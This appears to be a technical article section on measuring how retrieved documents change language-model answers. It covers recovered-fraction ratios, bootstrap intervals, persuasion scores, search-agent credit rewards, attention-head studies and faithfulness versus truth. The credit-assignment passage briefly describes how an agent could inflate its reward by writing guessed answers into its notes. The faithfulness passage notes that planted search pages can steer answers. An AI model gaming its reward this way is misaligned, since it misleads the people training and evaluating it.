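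The fraction doesn't show whether the search system missed the decisive passage for question 4 or the model failed to use it. To find out, the evaluator checks whether the passage was in the input and, if it wasn't, adds it and runs the question again. Suppose it was missing, and adding it raises the probability to 0.60. The mean Brier score falls to 0.053 and the recovered fraction rises to 0.91. The search system's omission then accounts for 0.54 of the possible gain, and the model's failure to fully use the evidence it received accounts for the remaining 0.09. If the passage had been in the input from the start, the whole shortfall of 0.63 would be due to the model's failure to use it.

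*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of repair for an entire dataset. The search system picked five Wikipedia pages per question. For 933 of the 2,391 questions, none was a gold page, so the researchers replaced the fifth page with one. They then ran each question with the gold page alone and with five copies of it. The difference between those two runs shows the effect of length and repetition, and the difference between the five copies and the five retrieved pages shows the effect of the other pages.

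They also shortened and rewrote the pages in 13 ways. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the rewritten page still contained the answer. So even when a search system finds the right page, a summarizer can cut the evidence before it reaches the model.

Retrieval can lose most of the possible gain before the model reads anything. On *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, GPT-4.1 scored 93.49% when given all the relevant documents and 14.58% when it had to find them by keyword search. The recovered fraction is at most 0.16, and lower if the model could answer any of the questions from memory. Even in the first condition, models didn't always receive all the evidence. Qwen3-32B scored 83.25%, and 50 of its errors arose because the documents were too long for its input.

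Pagadala and colleagues split the loss into stages, using questions that the models had first answered wrongly on the same test. Putting the gold page at the top of the first search results raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points, although the model opened a decisive page in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the model's input raised accuracy by 57 points. The same changes raised Nemotron's accuracy by 10 and 26 points. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit, then returned no answer. Those runs belong in a separate category because a better search system wouldn't have helped. The sizes of the accuracy gains are rough because there were only 25 or 26 questions per model.

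### Xia's four conditions

Xia builds a complete protocol around the recovered fraction, under the name Oracle-Reference Normalized Context Utilization (ONCU). "Oracle" is the field's word for a condition in which the evaluator hands the model the right evidence. Each question runs under four conditions, with the same model, answer format and scoring:

- no evidence
- the full input, with the gold passages among distracting ones
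- the passages that a search system selects from the full input
- the gold passages alone

For a score where higher is better,

ONCU = (S_c − S_none) / (S_gold − S_none)

where S_c is the score with either the full input or the selected passages.

Xia uses imaginary pairs of systems to show that the ratio needs all three scores. Two systems that both score 0.60 with documents may have scored 0.10 and 0.50 without them. In another pair, both systems gain 0.30 from the documents, but the gold evidence alone would have given one a gain of 0.40 and the other 0.80. The first achieved 75% of its possible gain and the second 38%.

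The experiment covered five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Each answered 200 synthetic questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA under all four conditions, for a total of 18,000 answers. The last two sets are multi-hop, so each question needs facts from more than one passage. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the gold answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A keyword search selected three chunks of text per question.

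Each cell shows the recovered fraction with the full input first and with the selected passages second:

| Model | Synthetic | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.25 |
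| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.31 |

Every model did better with the selected passages than with the full input on the synthetic questions, but better with the full input on the multi-hop questions. The raw scores show the same pattern. For example, Qwen3-14B scored 0.01 on the synthetic questions without evidence, 0.53 with the full input, 0.99 with the selected passages and nearly 1.00 with the gold passages. Its scores on HotpotQA, in the same order, were 0.30, 0.69, 0.56 and 0.80.

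The multi-hop loss occurred mostly because the model never received the necessary evidence. The keyword search found all the necessary passages for only 54% of the HotpotQA questions and 37% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA ones. Better search methods that selected 16 chunks reduced the loss. For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, they raised the fraction recovered from 0.64 to as much as 0.76, compared with 0.91 from the full input.

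The synthetic loss looks like the opposite failure, because the full input always contained the evidence. Xia followed it up with 3,200 synthetic questions at four input lengths. Qwen2.5-14B recovered 0.999 of the possible gain at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, it recovered all of the possible gain when the evidence was in the last tenth of the input and almost none when it was in the first eight tenths. Xia reads this as models failing to find and use evidence in long inputs.

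Another possible explanation is that the model received only the last 5,000 tokens or so of every input. Multiplying each fraction by the length gives about 4,000, 4,800, 4,800 and 5,200 tokens, which fits that explanation, and Qwen3-14B's figures are almost the same. Xia set the input limit to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented truncation, and left 32,000-token inputs out of the main comparison in case they overflowed. The regularity is still suspicious. Counting the tokens that the model actually processed would show whether it overlooked the evidence or never received it. The same doubt applies to the synthetic column of the table, which includes inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

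### Where the ratio breaks down

The recovered fraction makes sense only if the gold evidence improves on the prior. Suppose a model scores 0.70 without documents, 0.60 with the gold evidence and 0.50 with the full input. The formula gives 2, which implies twice the possible gain even though the documents lowered the score. If the first two scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. A very small improvement can also inflate the ratio. For example, scores of 0.70 without documents, 0.71 with the gold evidence and 0.75 with the full input give a ratio of 5.

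Xia treats the ratio as invalid when the score with gold evidence is no higher than the score from the prior alone. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) uses a ratio of the same form to study strong models trained by weak ones, and also calls it invalid when the baseline scores higher than the supposed ceiling.

Dropping the invalid cases changes what the average describes. Xia grouped questions by type, calculated a ratio for each group and averaged the valid ratios. On HotpotQA, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups were invalid for each of the three main models. Those groups held only 13 to 16 of the 200 questions, so some were tiny, but a valid group of one question would have had the same weight in the average as a large group. Documents can also lower scores in the dropped groups. On its invalid groups, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.775 without evidence and 0.651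 with the full input, and its recovered fraction of 0.72 excludes this loss. In a side experiment that calculated the ratio for each question, about 40% of the HotpotQA questions were invalid.

Pooling all the questions before dividing avoids most of this. Gemma 3 12B recovered 0.48 of the possible gain from the full input and 0.17 from the selected passages, calculated from the mean scores on all 500 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Xia's averages over valid groups are 0.37 and 0.22. Both methods show a larger share recovered from the full input, but the gap is about twice as large with pooling.

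Values above 1 are legitimate because the gold evidence is a reference point, and other documents can lead to higher scores. On the synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.98 with the selected passages and 0.91 with the gold ones, for a ratio of 1.08. The selected passages may have included helpful neighbouring text that the gold ones lacked. A value well above 1 is still a good reason to check whether the gold passages are complete.

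Xia's main results are clipped, so values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The unclipped values are in the released files. Clipping can make useless documents look helpful. For example, if chance moves one group's ratio to 0.3 and another's to −0.3, the average is 0 without clipping and 0.15 with it. In the four-question example, the average of the questions' separate recovered fractions is 0.65, or 0.72 if they are clipped first. The pooled figure is 0.37.

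### Intervals and what to report

Because every condition uses the same questions, the margin of error should take the pairing into account. Suppose documents raise a model's accuracy on 100 questions from 60% to 70%, correcting 14 wrong answers but making 4 right ones wrong. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −3 to 23 points. Pairing the runs, by working from the change on each question, gives about 2 to 18 points, because questions that are easy or hard in both runs no longer add noise. Averaging several answers to each question also reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

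The bootstrap extends this to the ratios:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed. Each question brings its scores from all the conditions with it.
2. Average the scores in each condition, then calculate the gain, the skill and the recovered fraction from those averages.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

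Versions of the same question have to stay together in resampling, because ten rewordings of one question are much closer to one observation than to ten. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions. It cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites cases in which the correct standard error was more than three times the usual one. Fasolino's test had 49 entries but only 37 different questions, and he resampled the 37.

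If the evaluator drops invalid groups, they have to repeat that step in each resampling draw. Xia resampled only the groups that were already valid, so those intervals leave out the uncertainty about which groups qualify. When Xia enlarged the HotpotQA set from 200 to 500 questions, the valid groups for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 29 of 38 to 43 of 46, and its recovered fraction with the full input fell from 0.91 to 0.85. If the gold evidence scores no higher than the prior in more than a few draws, the recovered fraction is too unstable to publish, and the evaluator should report only the gain.

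A full report begins with the raw scores, from which readers can recalculate everything else. For the four questions it would be:

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score without documents | 0.325 | |
| Mean Brier score with the full documents | 0.216 | |
| Mean Brier score with the gold evidence alone | 0.026 | |
| Gain from the full documents | 0.109 | −0.09 to 0.34 |
| Skill over the prior | 0.34 | −0.25 to 0.93 |
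| Recovered fraction | 0.37 | −0.29 to 0.95 |
| Wrong priors corrected | 1 of 2 | |
| Right priors spoiled | 0 of 2 | |
| Questions on which the gold evidence beat the prior | 4 of 4 | |

Four questions allow only 256 equally likely draws, so these intervals come from listing all of them. The intervals are so wide that the documents could have been harmful or nearly perfect. The results for a test with groups of questions would also include a line for each group with its size and raw scores, even if the ratio is invalid for that group.

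## Measuring how far documents move an answer

An evaluator needs a gold answer to calculate skill over the prior, and some questions don't have one. A newspaper that tests a search assistant on this morning's queries has no answer key yet, and experts may disagree about the answers to other questions. The evaluator can still measure influence by comparing the model's answers with and without the documents. This comparison shows how far the documents moved the answer, but not whether they made it more accurate.

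### From counting answers to comparing probabilities

The simplest measure of influence is the memorization ratio, the share of answers that follow the prior rather than the document. It works only in a knowledge conflict, and it misses changes in confidence. If a false document lowers the probability of the model's prior answer from 0.95 to 0.55, that answer is still the most likely one, so the ratio is the same as if the document had no effect.

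Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score that captures such changes:

Persuasion = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here q is the question, c is the document (or "context"), and the sum runs over every possible answer a. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence and write it KL(p(A | c, q) || p(A | q)). It is 0 if the document doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. In the example above, with two possible answers, it is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.95) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.05), or 0.69 nats.

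A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the document. If a true document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.99, its persuasion is only 0.02 nats, because there was little left to change. When evaluators estimate persuasion by sampling replies, it can become infinite, as the log score can, if an answer appears in the replies with the document but never in those without it. Evaluators therefore need to assign a small probability to answers they haven't seen.

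The persuasion score describes one document's effect on one question. To describe how easily documents in general sway the answer to a question, Du and colleagues average the persuasion score over contexts, weighting each by its probability:

Susceptibility = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

This average equals the mutual information between the context and the answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It ranges from 0, if the context makes no difference, to the entropy of the answers, if the context completely determines the answer.

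This definition obtains p(A | q) by averaging the model's answers over all the contexts, and that average can differ from the model's prior. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 without a document, and each of two equally likely documents raises this to 0.9. The average over the documents is also 0.9, so the persuasion and susceptibility scores are both 0, even though each document moved the answer by 1.15 nats when measured from the prior. The scores capture how much the answer depends on which document the model gets, while the shift from the prior captures the effect of getting a document at all. To measure that shift, p(A | q) should come from the run without documents.

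### Which contexts persuade, and which questions are easily swayed

Du and colleagues expected documents to have less influence on answers about familiar people and places. For instance, "Harry hugged Voldemort" should barely change a model's answer about how friendly those two are, while "Susie hugged Alia" could determine the answer for two unfamiliar people.

To test this, they took 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, from YAGO, a public database. For each kind they collected 50 real names and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They then wrote 600 short contexts, a third of them plain ("The capital of X is Y"), a third assertive ("Definitely, the capital of X is Y") and a third negated. They asked six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each question in four forms, two open and two yes/no.

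On open questions, it mattered most whether a context named the person or place in the question. Contexts that did were significantly more persuasive for 95% to 100% of the kinds of fact, depending on the model. Assertive wording mattered mainly on yes/no questions. Negated contexts were often more or less persuasive than plain ones, depending on the fact. Du and colleagues suspect that some of these effects are word associations, with "definitely" raising the probability of "Yes" and "not" raising that of "No". A context can therefore have a high persuasion score even if the model doesn't use the fact in it.

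The results for familiar names were weaker. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and 61 with yes/no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The pattern was clearer in the maximum scores, because very common names seldom scored high, while rare names scored both high and low.

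Du and colleagues also checked whether persuasive contexts led the model to give the answer in the context. For 59% of the kinds of fact, when the questions were open, contexts that led the model to their answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that did not. For yes/no questions, this was true of 34% of the kinds of fact. The score often rises for reasons other than agreement with the document, so evaluators should also record which answer the model moved towards.

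Two features of the design limit what the scores mean. To save computation, Du and colleagues used only the probabilities of the next token, which can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" if both begin with the token "New". And each name appeared in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so its susceptibility score mostly reflects statements about other people or places. To measure how easily real documents sway a model, an evaluator should average over the documents that the model's search system returns.

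### Movement is not improvement

Suppose a right document and a wrong one each change the answer to a yes/no question:

| | Right document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer without the document | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the correct answer with the document | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Persuasion | 1.15 nats | 1.15 nats |
| Brier score without and with the document | 0.64, then 0.01 | 0.04, then 0.81 |
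| Change in the log of the correct answer's probability | +1.50 nats | −2.08 nats |

In both cases, the probability of one answer rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and that of the other falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The persuasion score is the same because the formula doesn't account for which answer is correct. Averaged over the two questions, the Brier score worsens from 0.34 to 0.41, so the skill over the prior is −0.21. An evaluator who ranked search systems by persuasion would rate a system that found convincing false pages as highly as one that found true pages. The evaluator also can't determine from a divergence which source the model should have followed.

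Persuasion equals the expected log-score gain if the model's new probabilities are accurate. For example, if an answer with a new probability of 0.9 is correct nine times in ten, the expected gain is 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08, or 1.15 nats. Evaluators can use this relation as a check on questions that have gold answers. If the average log-score gain is far below the average persuasion, the documents moved the model further than their accuracy justified. In the table, the average gain is −0.29 nats and the average persuasion is 1.15.

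### The log-score gain and usable information

The log-score gain is closely related to V-usable information, a measure of how hard a dataset is for a given family of models, V. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) starts from the observation that encrypting a text removes none of its information in the classical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the encrypted text is useless to an ordinary language model. V-usable information counts only what the models in V can extract. For example, a contract in a language that a model can't read contains the notice period but gives the model little usable information about it.

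To measure this, Ethayarajh and colleagues train two copies of a model. One learns to predict the correct labels from the inputs. The other sees an empty input every time, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information of an example with input x and correct label y is

PVI = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ is the copy trained with inputs and g is the copy trained without. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and g gives it 0.2, the PVI is 2.17 bits, which is the same as 1.50 nats. The average over all examples is the V-information of the dataset.

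PVI uses the same arithmetic as the log-score gain from documents, but a different no-input model. The log-score gain uses one model with fixed weights for both runs, while Ethayarajh and colleagues train a separate copy for the empty input. A single PVI can be negative, but true V-information can't be, because a model trained on useless inputs can learn to ignore them. A fixed model can't learn to ignore misleading documents, so they can make its average log-score gain negative.

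The empty input also removes the question, whereas a test of documents keeps the question in both runs. A variant called conditional V-information is therefore a closer match, because it gives both copies some shared information and measures what the rest of the input adds. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied it to social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Fifty potentially offensive words contained 0.490 bits of usable information about the label on their own, and only slightly less, 0.482 bits, beyond what the post's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) already gave. In a test of documents, the question takes the place of the sentiment and the documents take the place of the words.

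Very negative PVI values can also reveal mistakes in the answer key. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, "Cynthia chewed." had a PVI of −3.5 bits. The dataset labels it ungrammatical, but Ethayarajh and colleagues think that label is wrong. If gold evidence sharply lowers the probability of a gold answer, the evaluator should check the answer before attributing the drop to a model error.

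### Crediting a search for what it found

The log-score gain can also serve as a reward in training. A search agent is a model that repeatedly writes out its reasoning, sends search queries and reads the results before answering. Developers often reward the whole sequence based on whether the final answer is correct. This gives no credit to a good search if the model misreads the result, and it rewards a pointless search when the model could have answered correctly without it.

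*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate reward for each search. After every search, a frozen copy of the model receives the question and all the documents found so far. The score is the average log-probability per token that this copy assigns to the reference answer. Each search gets credit for the increase in this score from that point until the last search.

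The frozen copy is given only the question and the documents, not the agent's reasoning or queries. If its input included those, the agent could raise the score by writing likely answers into its notes. Suppose a search about the Pope finds nothing useful, but the agent writes "It's probably Leo XIV" before searching again. With this note in its input, the frozen copy would give "Leo XIV" a higher probability, and the search would appear to have helped. Without the notes, the score can't change unless a search finds something new. The same precaution makes sense when evaluating agents, because the text before an agent's final answer usually includes its own guesses as well as the evidence.

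One example in the paper has three searches. The score starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after the second returns a distracting result, and stays there when the third returns documents the agent has already seen. Together, the documents raise the score by 1. An alternative version of the method limits each change to 2 in either direction. The first gain and the later loss then cancel, so the first search gets no credit. In both versions, a search that finds nothing new gets no positive credit.

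Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and tested them on 51,713 questions from seven datasets. Compared with rewarding final answers alone, the better version of their training method raised average accuracy from 37.2% to 38.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 37.8% to 42.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The share of the smaller model's runs that repeated a search query also fell from 42% to 25%.

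How the credit is applied in training matters as much as the score. When Wang and colleagues applied the credit only to the words of the query, and not to the reasoning that led to it, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 35.3%, lower than when it was trained without the extra reward.

The score can also undervalue necessary evidence. An agent looking for the nationality of a film's director may first need a page that names the director. That page may not raise the probability of the final answer until a second page supplies the nationality. The method also scores only one wording of the reference answer. Because it needs a reference answer, it can't replace persuasion when there is no answer key.

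### Long answers, one claim at a time

A long answer can take one sentence from a document and the next from memory, and a single score doesn't show which came from where. *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt et al., 2025) presents CoPE, a method that splits both the documents and the answer into short factual statements. A separate program checks whether the documents imply each statement in the answer. If they imply 14 of 20 statements, the contextual knowledge score is 70, and CoPE labels the other six as parametric knowledge. CoPE also divides the documents into quarters and calculates how much of each quarter appears in the answer.

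Tao and colleagues gave six models up to 50 sentences from Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish or Danish and asked them to write about the topic. In English, most models' scores levelled off at about 70 to 75 as the researchers added sentences. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55.

All the models used the first quarter of the text most and the last quarter least, which Tao and colleagues call "lost in the later". Position itself seems to matter. Wikipedia articles begin with the most important facts, but when the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions, the pattern shifted by only about 5%. Prompting the models to use only the supplied text and to draw evenly on all of it made the pattern much flatter. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

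CoPE measures context faithfulness rather than dependence. The models had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training, so a statement that matches the article could have come from memory. To help separate memory from use of the article, Tao and colleagues ran a smaller test on 20 topics, swapping names in the articles to make every sentence false. GPT-4o's score fell from 72 to 69 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 76 to 65. A model is unlikely to produce those false statements from memory, so most of the agreement must have come from the text. An evaluator could also check this by having the model write about each topic without the article and counting how many of its statements the article supports.

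The parametric label is even less certain. Tao and colleagues call it purely behavioural because it covers anything the documents don't imply, including new inferences. The reasoning models' low scores may mean that they relied more on memory, or that they drew more of their own conclusions from the text.

Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, test for dependence more directly by removing evidence. They extract the separate claims from the retrieved documents, delete one claim, and measure how much less probable the finished answer becomes. The probability is the geometric mean over the answer's tokens:

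Relative contribution = (confidence with all claims − confidence without this claim) / confidence with all claims

They applied this to GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5's answers to 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure. Removing one claim lowered confidence by 1% to 2% on average, with the largest drops at about 10%. Some removals made the answer more probable, which suggests that the removed claim had been a distraction.

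Averaging over a long answer can hide the effect of a decisive claim. Suppose a claim determines only two of an answer's 200 tokens, the ones that give a flood's height. If removing the claim lowers the probability of each of those two tokens from 0.9 to 0.1, the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole answer falls by only about 2%. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring only the tokens that state the fact. Repetition can also hide a claim's effect. If two documents give the same height, removing either one changes little, though removing both could change the answer.

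The experiment has a further weakness. It needs token probabilities that neither GPT-4o nor Gemini provides, so Shomee and colleagues calculated them by running the answers through two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The results therefore show which claims help a small model predict the answer, not which claims GPT-4o or Gemini used. Human judgement is a weak check here, because the correlation between pairs of annotators rating the use of context was only 0.35. Where possible, it is better to delete the claim and have the original model answer again.

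### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also study how the model gets from the documents to an answer. A language model processes text in layers, each with several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the result. Some researchers have proposed that certain heads supply facts from memory and others copy facts from the context. If this were true, an evaluator could tell whether an answer came from memory or the context by checking which heads were active.

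Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can support both the answer in the supplied text and the answer the model learned in training. They set the output of individual heads in a small Gemma model to zero and measured how this changed the probabilities of its answers to questions about capital cities. One condition supplied a sentence naming the wrong capital, and another supplied a paragraph arguing for it.

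When the false answer came from a single sentence, the four heads whose removal most increased its probability seemed to be memory heads, since the model followed the context more without them. But with the longer paragraph, removing two of the four lowered that probability. Removing one of these two raised it by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

Removing several heads at once also had unpredictable effects. With the false paragraph, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers removed the most effective head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but only to 0.14 when they removed the top ten.

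Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of two layers, each with one head. The model has to learn both to recall a fact about a subject and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. They show that ordinary training can lead the second head to do both. If a text contains cues for both tasks, the stronger one determines the answer. When the model copies, both heads appear to be context heads. But if a researcher removes the first head, the second can no longer copy and starts recalling the fact, so removing the second head as well eliminates the recall that the researcher wanted to bring out.

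JuICE, a method for changing how much a model follows its context, runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected attention heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them, positive or negative, to the same heads' outputs. When the Gemma model was given false paragraphs, this raised its accuracy across six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%. With different settings, JuICE can also make a model follow its context more.

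Li and colleagues changed the heads and observed the result, so their experiments are good evidence that those heads affect the answer. But the experiments don't show where an answer came from in an ordinary run. A head that supplies a memory for one input may copy from the context for another, so seeing that a head is active doesn't show which source the model used.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tried to judge documents from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing those activations. To compute a score, they measured how similar the model's internal state at each word of the answer is to the parts of the document that received the most attention. They then subtracted a scaled measure of how much the feed-forward networks changed the prediction, which they used as a rough sign of reliance on memory.

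They tested it on trivia questions with a true document and a version in which another model had replaced the correct answer. Averaged over four models, the score was higher for the true document 79% of the time. When the researchers asked the models how confident they were with each document, the models reported higher confidence for the true one only about 20% of the time. Equal ratings counted as failures, so the 20% may partly reflect models giving both documents the same rating.

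A low score may mean that the document disagreed with the model's prior, not that it was false, because the models could already answer many of the questions without a document. FutureBench's questions about recent events would be a better test, because the models could answer few of them correctly from memory. Liu and colleagues only observed the activations, so their results show that activations can help predict whether a document is useful, but not that the measured features caused the answer.

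*LLM Microscope* also reports that the activations at the first word of an answer can predict whether the answer is correct with about 75% accuracy. By comparison, always guessing the more common outcome on the trivia questions was right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

A third kind of internal measurement concerns a much simpler prior. With little context to go on, a model tends to predict words that are common in its training text, such as "the". Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's final layer of weights approximately encodes these word frequencies. They split each prediction into two parts:

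p(word | context) ∝ p(word in training text)^λ × L(word)

L is the part that depends on the context, and λ measures how much the prediction relies on word frequency. At λ = 1 the frequencies have their full effect, at 0 they have none, and below 0 the model favours rare words.

Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ fell quickly as the models received more text, then levelled off. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, so more text alone wasn't enough to lower it. When they joined two unrelated articles in the middle of a passage, λ jumped at the join and then fell again.

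They also tested the effect of λ by changing it. Reducing it by 35% at every word cut the errors of Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems by 14%, from about 12.3% of problems to 10.5%. A change of the same size in a random direction made the results worse. In one problem, the unmodified model left out the host of a birthday party when dividing the cookies. With λ reduced, the model wrote the rarer word "invited" instead of a comma, and then included the host. The causal evidence is strongest for this model. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine models and found some improvement at the best setting for each, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two. Choosing the best of several settings also tends to exaggerate the gain.

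A low λ shows that a model is relying on more than word frequency, but it doesn't show whether that is supplied evidence or remembered facts. Suppose a model is given a current news report that names Leo XIV as Pope. Its answer depends on much more than how common the words are, whether it follows the report or disregards it and names Francis from memory. A coherent false report could lower λ as much as a true one.

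## Deciding when documents ought to change the answer

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gave models a school science question asking why a tree branch floats on water, together with a passage claiming that wood is magnetic. Under its answer key, "Wood is magnetic" is correct and "Wood is buoyant" is an error. An evaluator testing for truth would mark the two answers the other way round. Every score depends on a gold answer, so the evaluator first has to choose whether to test for agreement with the passage or for truth.

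FaithEval contains about 1,000 questions of this kind. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of them correctly without passages. When given the false passages, it gave the passages' answers 47.5% of the time. That is poor context faithfulness, since people scored 95% on a sample of the same task. But if answers are judged by whether they are true, the 47.5% that followed the passages are the errors.

The same replies therefore receive a negative or positive skill score depending on which answers count as correct. If each reply names only one option, the skill over the prior is −11.8 or lower against the true answers and at least 0.45 against the passages' answers. The negative score is so extreme because the prior was nearly perfect.

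The standards can also diverge in FaithEval's two other parts. In one, the passages lack the answer and the correct reply is "unknown", so a model that supplies the true answer from memory fails. In the other, two documents disagree and the correct reply is "conflict". For example, one document gives the tiger's name in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and the other gives it as William Shakespeare. The GPT-4 models reported such conflicts 89% of the time on average, and the Phi-3 models 6%. The instruction to report conflicts lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

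### The case for each standard

The best argument for faithfulness is that many documents, such as leases and patient records, contain facts a model can't have learned. Sometimes the user also wants to know a document's claims, true or not. A summary of a mistaken article should include the mistaken claims, and a question about a novel should be answered from the novel. Faithfulness is also easier to check, because the grader needs only the document. Ming and colleagues stress health care, finance and law, where an answer the documents don't support can do serious harm.

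The argument for putting truth ahead of faithfulness to documents is that people who search the web usually want to know about the world. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. A system that always follows its documents also lets anyone who can get a page into the search results control its answers.

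Faithfulness to the document is therefore the better standard when the user chose the document and asks about it, while truth is better when a search system chose the document and the user asks about the world. Many requests fall in between, and for those the instructions need to specify which standard applies.

### Documents only, documents first, memory first

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three instructions. "Context-exclusive" means that the model must answer from the documents or reply "I don't know". "Context-first" lets it use memory when the documents don't help. "Memory-first" lets it use the documents when it is unsure. They combined each instruction with documents that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. For a model whose prior for the current Pope is Leo XIV, the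 correct answers would be:

| Instruction | Current news report | Old page naming Francis | Page from a cookbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Leo XIV | Francis | I don't know |
| Documents first | Leo XIV | Francis | Leo XIV |
| Memory first | Leo XIV | Leo XIV | Leo XIV |

Wu and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models on three datasets, with one relevant passage among as many as 1,000. On their main measure, a model succeeds on a question only if it answers correctly in all nine combinations. No model reached 50% on any dataset. The measure is very strict, since a model that was right 92% of the time in each combination, independently, would pass all nine only 47% of the time.

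The results are more useful when separated by whether the passage agreed with the model's memory. When it agreed, telling Qwen2.5-7B to use only the documents lowered its accuracy by up to 12 points. In a sample of these new errors, at least 84% were "I don't know" responses. When the passage contradicted memory, the Qwen models were up to about 20 points more accurate under this instruction than under the other two, but the Llama models were up to 10 points less accurate. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an instruction that makes one model follow its documents will do the same for another.

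Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, kept the model's knowledge fixed and varied the task. They began with facts that a model consistently accepted and paired them with passages that agreed with them, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. The agreeing and plausible passages came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o wrote the absurd ones, so differences in style may affect the comparison. Sun and colleagues then turned the same facts into five tasks, each with its own correct response:

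- Copy out the sentence that answers the question: the passage's sentence.
- Answer from the passage alone: the passage's answer.
- Answer from memory and ignore the passage: the answer the model already accepted.
- Combine the passage with memory: both answers.
- Answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to prefer: both answers.

Contradictions made little difference to copying but lowered scores on the tasks that required knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When it had to answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with agreeing passages to 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with absurd ones. So the same model sometimes relied on its memory when told to use only the passage, and on the passage when told to use only its memory.

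Adding an explanation to a contradictory passage helped models answer from the passage but hurt them when they had to answer from memory. Repeating the passage to the same length also helped with the first task and hurt the second less. A developer who improves a score on passage-based questions this way may make the model worse at other work. Models newer than GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, may be better at following instructions to answer from the passage or from memory.

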